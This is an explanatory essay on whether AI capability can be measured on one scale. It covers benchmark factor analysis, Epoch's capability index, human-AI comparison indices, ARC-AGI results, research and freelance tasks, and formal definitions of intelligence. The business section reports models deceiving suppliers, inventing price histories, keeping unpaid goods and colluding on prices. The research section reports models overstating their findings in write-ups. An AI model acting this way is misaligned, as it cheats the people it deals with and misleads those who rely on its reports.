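A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the recorded scores. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150.

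Unlike an IQ, an index value is not a position in a population. On any one benchmark, a ten-point gain multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by the same amount anywhere on the scale. In the table, a 20-point gain multiplies it by about 7.4. But the zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75. A model's value can also change when Epoch adds new models or benchmarks, even if the model's own results have not changed. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, considers this instability a serious weakness.

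The method assumes a single dimension, because it gives each model only one value of *C*. A model that is very good at mathematics and poor at everything else will get a middling value, which predicts too low a score in mathematics and too high a score elsewhere. Epoch reports that such errors are small for most models, which is evidence that one number is a good approximation. But Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being excellent in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

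A single number also separates strong models from weak ones better than it ranks the strongest. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimated the general factor for more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, allowing for differences in how people had built and submitted them. The resulting ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86, but only one of the roughly forty models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of the new ranking.

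### Why do the scores go together?

The simplest explanation is that later models are better at everything. Suppose two skills are unrelated. Four models from 2023 score either 10 or 20 on each skill, in all four combinations, and four models from 2026 do the same with scores of 80 or 90. The correlation between the skills is zero within each year but 0.98 across all eight models. This problem arises in Epoch AI's data, where one benchmark has results for models from 2019 to 2025. Models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

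To allow for this, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen over time. Models that were ahead of the trend on one benchmark tended to be ahead on the others, with an average correlation of 0.71. After this adjustment, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

Zhu made a similar adjustment. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, but after the adjustment one factor still passed the strict test and no second factor did. When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% with the adjustment, though the true fall could be zero or twice as big. Progress over time makes the general factor look stronger than it is among models of the same age, but does not create it.

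Zhu also points out that adjusting for release date removes real progress. Someone choosing between two current models should look at the adjusted figures, but someone asking whether AI has improved across the board since 2019 should use the unadjusted ones, because the adjustment removes the improvement they want to measure.

Models also differ in size, usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54, somewhat more than brain size correlates with intelligence among people. Kearns argues that the general factor mostly reflects size. Adjusting for size cut the average correlation between the 19 puzzle types from 0.64 to 0.48. In Kearns's preferred analysis, the dominant factor also splits into two large factors and a smaller one.

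The split is weaker evidence than it seems. Kearns both added size to the analysis and rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom. The rescaling alone produced almost the same split. The 0.48 correlation that remains after adjusting for size is about the same as the average correlation between human tests.

The factor would still be real even if size explained all of it. If making a model bigger improves nearly all its scores, then size is a common cause of those scores. Researchers have been unable to find such a cause for human *g*. Kearns is right, though, that size is something engineers choose and not itself an ability.

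Differences in training data could also explain why some models do better than others across many subjects. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, but the models differ in how much text they learn from and how good it is. A large sample of the internet contains some mathematics, law and history, so a model that learns from more of it will tend to improve at all three. This explanation resembles Thomson's theory of overlapping bonds.

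Copying contributes to the general factor. Hardy and colleagues note that many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few originals, so their scores are not really independent. But Ilić and Gignac got very similar results whether they kept 591 models or 2,415, which suggests that copying is not the main explanation.

### Deep or contingent?

The remaining explanation is that developers work on many abilities at once. Customers want one model that can write, program and do mathematics, so companies may improve each ability separately and release the improvements together. Scores would then rise together even if improving one ability did nothing to improve the others.

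Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so it is hard to tell from the scores which world we are in. Psychologists have the same difficulty explaining human *g*.

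Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text, yet they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improvement on one task spread freely to others. But they might buy it even in a deep world, if it were the best way to raise the underlying ability.

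The results of Hardy and colleagues suggest a mixture. Larger models reliably had more of the general factor, as expected in a deep world. Beyond that, size made little difference to most benchmark-specific skills, although it did help with factual knowledge. Models trained to follow instructions had much more of the skill specific to an instruction-following benchmark, and less of the skill specific to a test of reasoning about long stories. Different people built these models in different ways, so the comparisons do not prove that the training caused either difference.

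Epoch proposes testing models on unusual tasks that they cannot have practised, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. If they do, that would support the deep view. This test is hard to run because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which creates a selection effect.

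An experiment would be more convincing. Unlike psychologists, who cannot copy a child, engineers can copy a model and train each copy differently. They could train one copy only on mathematics and another only on legal writing, with the same computing power, and then test both on tasks far from either subject. In a deep world, both copies would improve on everything by similar amounts, while in a contingent world each would improve only in its own subject. If the result fell in between, the gain on unrelated tasks relative to the gain in the trained subject would measure how deep general capability is.

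The answer matters for forecasting. In a deep world, a model that becomes much better at mathematics should also become better at tasks nobody trained it for. In a contingent world, Epoch writes, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Progress could still be fast and broad as long as companies had the money and training data, but abilities that nobody worked on would lag behind.

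### Uneven abilities and a strong general factor

The ADeLe Team objects to this approach. Factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ, so it misses any ability that all of them have or all of them lack. A factor may therefore appear or disappear just because a new generation of models replaces an old one. The team also thinks it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others.

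The first objection is sound, but the second is not. Here are invented scores for three models:

| | Competition mathematics | Legal questions | Counting objects in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 85 | 15 |

Every correlation here is exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance. Model C scores higher than model B on every task, and B scores higher than A, so the ranking is clear. Yet all three models are extremely uneven. This is possible because a general factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes how one model's abilities vary from task to task, usually compared with what people find easy or hard.

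The team instead chooses the abilities in advance. Its method, ADeLe, rates how much of each of 18 abilities a task requires, then uses a model's successes and failures to build a profile of how much of each ability the model has. The team tested it on 15 models, the most advanced being OpenAI's o1. Given one question that a model would get right and one that it would get wrong, both from kinds of task not used in building the profile, the method could tell which was which 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

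A profile of this kind can include abilities that all current models lack, which matters when the comparison includes people. An ordinary adult might score 10 on the mathematics in the table, 30 on the legal questions and 100 on counting the objects. Adding this person would leave the three models in the same order, but the person would score higher than each model on at least one test and lower on at least one other.

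## Comparing people and AI systems on the same tests

To find out whether people fit on the same scale as AI systems, researchers need scores for both on the same tests.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has twice tried to compare people and AI systems on the same tests. Its *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and treats groups of people as if they were extra models. An "Average Human" is a crowd worker or ordinary volunteer, and a "Skilled Generalist" has an advanced education in another field. A "Domain Expert" is typically a PhD-level specialist in the subject, and a "Top Performer" has an exceptional score. The lab took all the human scores from published studies.

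With all 38 tests included, average people came out as more capable than experts, partly because of missing data. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which the index treats as hard because AI models used to fail them, while skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests. When the researchers gave generalists and experts full marks on every test where average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above average people.

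The other part of the problem would remain even with complete data. In one of the tests, described in Epoch AI's *VPCT*, test-takers see a ball above a set of ramps and predict which bucket it will fall into. Three volunteers got every question right. GPQA Diamond, another of the tests, consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Highly educated people from other fields scored 22% on it, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models have done the opposite, scoring well on the science questions and badly on the ball questions.

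If capability is a single axis, the more capable of two test-takers has the higher expected score on every test. So if a person is expected to beat a model on the ball test and the model is expected to beat the person on the science test, each would have to be more capable than the other, which is impossible.

The lab's first solution was to remove eight tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. The human groups then fell into the expected order, and the domain experts scored level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. But removing those tests leaves out many things that people do better than machines, so the scale mainly covers technical and scientific questions.

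### The four-axis index

In September 2026 the lab published a second version, which restores the missing tests and gives every person or model four skills instead of one. Each test has a difficulty and four weights, which are never negative and determine how much each skill counts. The expected score is

*f* + (1 − *f*) / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + *a*₃*s*₃ + *a*₄*s*₄ − *D*)))

Here *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the test-taker's skills, *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the test's weights, *D* is its difficulty, and *f* is the expected score from guessing. If each question has four options, *f* is 25%.

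An invented example with two skills shows how this solves the problem. The puzzle test gives puzzle skill a weight of 1.5 and science skill a weight of 0, and the science test does the reverse. The mixed test gives each skill a weight of 0.75. All three tests have a difficulty of zero, and guessing helps only on the science test, which has four answer options.

| | Puzzle skill | Science skill | Puzzle test | Science test | Mixed test |
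|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | −1 | 95% | 39% | 68% |
| Model | −1 | 2 | 18% | 96% | 68% |

The person does better on puzzles and the model on science, which could not happen if ability were a single dimension. They tie on the mixed test because the formula lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, which is a substantial assumption. In Kovacs and Conway's theory of human intelligence, for example, weak executive processes limit a person's performance however good their other skills are. The lab also tried a version in which a test requires all its skills at once, but could not compute a stable solution.

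The researchers derived the four skills by fitting the formula to the scores, rather than choosing them in advance. They then named each skill after the tests that depended on it most purely. "Fluid Intelligence" is therefore a label for a group of puzzle tests, not evidence that models solve them the way people do.

Four axes predicted held-back scores far better than one, improving a standard measure of predictive accuracy by about 30 standard errors. Four axes also did better than three. Zhu found that extra factors add only a little information among models alone, so including people seems to make the extra dimensions much more important.

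The lab compared the best models with nine human groups at the end of August 2026:

| Axis | Tests that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 (puzzles with coloured grids), VPCT | Above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above all nine groups |
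| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks in software, freelance work and video games | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but no leading model has taken the main tests |

AI models lead human experts by a wide margin on individual science tests. On GPQA Diamond, experts answering questions in their own subject scored 81%, and the best model scored 95%. On the hazardous chemistry questions, the figures were 43% and 81%. But every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups on the science axis, including models that nobody would have trusted to run a laboratory. The lab concludes that these tests mostly reward remembering facts from across a field, which is only a small part of doing science.

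If recent trends continued, the lab expected models to match the experts on Fluid Intelligence by spring 2027 and the top performers by mid-2028. It expected them to outperform a committee of experts on Agentic Capabilities by mid-2027.

### Why the human comparisons are fragile

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, very different sets of skills and weights fit about equally well. The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, though the data can outweigh this. The second is a strict requirement that a domain expert be at least as good as a skilled generalist on all four skills, and a committee at least as good as any of its members.

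The strict assumption is reasonable, but it means that we cannot use the index to test whether people form such a neat hierarchy. None of the expert groups in the lab's data had taken any of the three tests that define the puzzle axis, so their lead over the models on that axis comes largely from the assumption that they are at least as good as the generalists. On the agentic axis, no human group had a score on the three defining tests.

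Even with these assumptions, four of the lab's ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on Fluid Intelligence and close to passing every human group on Agentic Capabilities. Both placements fit the scores equally well.

The forecasts are also weak because they extend a straight line on a scale whose spacing depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to capability scales in general. Suppose someone's chance of beating you on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. A common formula treats these as two equal steps, but the person may not have gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. As with Alexander's two spacings of the IQ scale, changing the spacing would change when a straight line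 reaches the experts' level.

The index is therefore good evidence that one axis is too few, but much weaker evidence of how far any model is above or below a particular group of people.

### Puzzle scores since the index

Newer results have overtaken the puzzle forecast. By November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second. In ARC Prize's data, average people scored 77% and 60%. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on the first set, and a panel of people together solved nearly all of the second. Experts could beat the model's scores by only a few points.

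A third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and no leading model scored even 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. The scoring made the gap look especially wide because it divides the number of moves a good human player needs by the number the model needs and squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many moves as the person to finish a level gets 1% for it.

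By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public and finds that the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It turned each game into a set of logical rules and kept track of the game in its own shorthand.

However, scores depend heavily on how testers set up the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, but at most 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score with similar changes, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Letting a model keep its reasoning seems the fairer comparison, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Some of the apparent gap in reasoning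 came from memory limits that the testers had imposed.

ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of human-like general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### An uneven profile

At the end of 2026, the clearest contrasts are between problems with checkable answers and more open-ended work. In November, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. A month earlier, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

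These results come from different systems, so they do not describe the abilities of any one system. GPT-5.6 Sol provides a clearer comparison, because the same model had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. A proof can be very hard to find, but a mathematician or a computer can check each step. Inventing a training method requires judgement about which experiments are worth running and when to abandon an idea.

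Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) observed this difficulty in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, when they gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats and continued in the same direction. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers who judged the attempts knew which work came from AI and may have preferred their own approach.

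Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger study that avoided some of these problems by hiding who had written what. The study compared research by 936 AI agents with recent papers by people. The agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity, but only 20% of it introduced a really new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. People chose the agents' broad themes, and the agents chose the specific questions.

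Abilities also vary within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates that, in October 2026, the company's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

AI systems fall further short of people on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of the projects. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with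 an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

Across this range of work, how long a job took a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for AI. The models' success rate did not fall as the human time rose. They could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finished in minutes some programming and digital art jobs that would have taken a person hours.

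Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also excludes physical labour and projects that require dealing directly with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, write that the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

### Persuasion, bargaining and business

A system could be excellent at mathematics and still be unable to persuade people or run an organisation. Researchers have measured persuasion more carefully than bargaining or business. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive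 than human opponents in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Both studies used older models, so current ones may do better. They also measured changes of opinion after short conversations, which is very different from keeping the support of colleagues or voters who have interests of their own.

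Most of the evidence about business comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated shops. In its main simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. It must find suppliers, bargain with them, set prices and handle complaints. GPT-6 Astra leads the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than having people play the game.

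The models cheated a good deal when bargaining. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get better deals from suppliers and misled them about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that in an earlier contest between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. The profits therefore overstate how well such bargaining would work outside a simulation, where a cheated supplier can refuse further orders or go to court.

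Real customers have been harder for AI shopkeepers to handle. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Wall Street Journal journalists later persuaded the AI running another vending machine to give away all its stock. A system can be good at persuading people but very bad at resisting persuasion, and anyone who holds money or authority needs both skills.

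In 2026 Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year. By September the shop was losing money fast and had few customers, according to a local news report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This is only one shop, and no human manager ran a similar one for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss was due to Luna rather than to other factors such as the rent.

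### Are the gaps closing?

Most of the measured gaps are closing, but at very different speeds. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1% to 100% in eight months, helped by the change in test conditions. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, partly because the testers gave the newer models better tools. Most of the work still fell short of professional quality. The best pass rate on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, is 46%.

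Business skill has improved less steadily. GPT-6 Astra made about 60% more in the vending simulation than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Claude Opus 5. Nobody has published a comparable series for persuasion or negotiation in real institutions, so it is much less certain how fast those abilities are improving.

AI systems' abilities would still be uneven if they caught up with people where they now lag. But a machine can be far more uneven than an expert and still match or beat the expert at everything, so unevenness doesn't show that AI cannot rank far above people. Current systems do not match skilled people at everything. They are still worse at some things, including much freelance work and open-ended research.

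Those weaknesses can matter more than you would guess from an average score. If a machine does nine steps of a ten-step project perfectly but gets the tenth right only a quarter of the time, it will finish only a quarter of such projects by itself. But if a person can take over the tenth step, the machine's strengths become useful long before it can do the whole project alone.

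## Defining one number for every possible mind

Neither human *g* nor the general factor in benchmark scores gives a number to a mind unlike those tested. To put every possible mind on one scale, we would need a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on who else takes the test.

The most exact definition of this kind comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to a definition of power. They then defined each part of the phrase mathematically.

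### Legg and Hutter's measure

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change strategy. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this format.

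An agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect there, and no environment may pay out more than 1 in total. The measure adds up these scores over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving each one a weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π, *V*(π, μ) is its expected reward in environment μ, and Σ sums over all environments. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A very short program can describe a row of a trillion zeros, but the shortest program for a record of a trillion coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record.

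There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

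An invented example with only three environments shows how the weights work:

| Environment | Shortest description | Weight | Flexible learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner's total is about 0.078 and the chess program's is about 0.001, so the learner scores 80 times as much despite being useless at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very basic program that remembers which action earned the most after each observation, because that program can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Programs that remember more steps or plan further ahead score higher. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

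Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

The measure also ignores how an agent works and how much computing power it uses. An impossibly large table of prepared responses could get a high score. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they care only about what an agent can do. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

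Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. One could estimate Υ by testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness later tried to turn the definition into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

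### The choice of reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that serves as the language. Suppose we switch to a machine with a built-in command for chess, so that chess takes 3 bits to describe and the guessing game takes 10. Then the chess program outscores the flexible learner, 0.125 to 0.016, though neither has changed.

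Switching machines changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a program that imitates the other. This makes the choice of machine unimportant for some purposes, such as predicting a long sequence, where it adds at most a fixed number of errors. But making an environment's description ten bits longer divides its weight by about a thousand, and Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change how agents compare.

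Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the change could be. The AIXI that is best according to one reference machine starts with a particular action. One possible environment never rewards an agent that starts with that action and gives the full reward to an agent that starts with any other. A second reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight by making every other program only about ten bits longer. Under the second machine, that same AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

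Leike and Hutter also proved that any strategy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine. Doing nothing scores this well if the machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then permanently cuts off all reward. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

An obvious objection is that these reference machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. However, it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that it be easy to translate between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by favouring machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but the calculation has no solution.

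Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for very capable agents, and they found that it made little difference to the ranking of the basic programs they compared. That is plausible when one agent is better at almost everything, but when two agents are good at different things, their ranking can depend on the machine. The formula therefore defines many possible scales, and someone still has to choose one.

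### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any such scale. They prove that all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, and some critics have inferred that universal intelligence cannot exist.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the theorem with the colour of the sky. In a small version of the example, the sky is either blue or green each day and has been blue for three days. One forecaster predicts blue for tomorrow, and another predicts green. There are 16 possible colour sequences over four days, and two of them fit the record: four blue days, or three blue days and then a green one. If all 16 are equally likely, each forecaster has a 50% chance of being right. The chances would be the same after a thousand years of blue skies, because one sequence would still continue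 with blue and another with green.

Now suppose simpler sequences are more likely, so that four blue days are four times as likely as three blue days and a green one. The first forecaster then has an 80% chance of being right. The theorem thus depends on weighting every problem equally, which Legg and Hutter's measure does not do.

Some unequal weightings also make all methods equally good, if they have the right kind of symmetry. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a method can beat chance when simpler problems count for more, but they call this result extremely weak because the guaranteed advantage may be tiny.

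Weighting all possible problems equally is a strange choice, because almost all of them have no pattern, so solving them is like predicting coin tosses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people actually care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. One mind can easily be better than another at these structured problems.

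The theorem shows that any ranking of minds needs unequal weights, but not which weights to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for their weights. There is a good case for this, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and an environment with a short description is not necessarily an important one. Chess already counts for little in Legg and Hutter's measure, and running a hospital would count for even less because it takes far longer to describe.

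### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) gives up on an absolute scale and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks. He created the original ARC puzzles to test this ability.

Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill because developers can make a program skilled at a task by training it on enough data. OpenAI trained a program called Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

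In a simplified form of Chollet's formula, each task contributes

value × skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average over the chosen tasks. Value is how much we care about the task. Difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far a good solution has to go beyond whatever worked in training. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system has at the start, and experience is how much relevant new information it receives while learning.

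Suppose two systems reach the same skill, which we count as 1, at a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.5. The first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

Current language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so one could outperform people at many tasks and still be less intelligent by this definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence, though it accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Someone who wants to know what a machine could do also needs to know its skills, however it got them.

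Chollet insists on a chosen range of tasks because even human intelligence is specialised. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested people at sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, the results would probably correlate, and we could extract a general factor of fitness. But a very fit person would still be helpless at the bottom of the ocean or on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

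Chollet acknowledges that the choice of tasks and their values is subjective. He recommends using tasks that matter to people, since those are the only ones we can currently assess. A fair comparison also requires that both systems start with similar knowledge and can learn the same tasks to the same level. The definition can therefore compare systems that are alike in these ways, but it does not rank all minds.

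### Which tasks count, and how much

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this problem has no solution. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To reduce it to one number, we would have to list the kinds of goals and environments, decide how much each one matters, and combine the results. They think any way of doing each of these things would be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different number.

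Here are three systems with invented scores out of ten:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total | Total if task 3 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 28 |

A scores higher than B overall when all tasks count equally, but lower when the third task counts double. A test designer could double that task's weight without deciding to. If task 3 is "understanding pictures", the designer could split it into "recognising objects" and "judging distances", and B would take the lead if both systems scored the same on each half as on the whole.

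The method of combining scores matters too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that a formula could give a low score to any system that is very bad at something important. Multiplying the scores has this effect, and it puts B ahead of A by 216 to 162 even with equal weights.

C dominates B, so it ranks above B whatever positive weights we choose. The order of A and B depends on the weights. If the first two tasks each have a weight of 1 and we add up the weighted scores, A leads whenever the third task has a weight below 1.5. People who disagree about the exact weight can therefore still agree that A is ahead, as long as they all think the third task matters no more than the others.

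Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right that there is no uniquely correct number, but how much this matters depends on which minds are being compared. They say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Abilities are correlated strongly enough among people, and even more strongly among language models, that most sensible weightings will give similar rankings within each group. The choice of weighting matters far more when comparing people with language models, because their profiles of abilities are so different.

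### Why complete dominance is rare

Dominance avoids the problem of weights, but it is a demanding standard. Suppose a machine competes with a person at 20 tasks and has a 95% chance of winning each one. If the results are independent, its chance of winning all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. With 100 tasks the chance is only 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of winning all 20, the machine would need a 99.7% chance on each.

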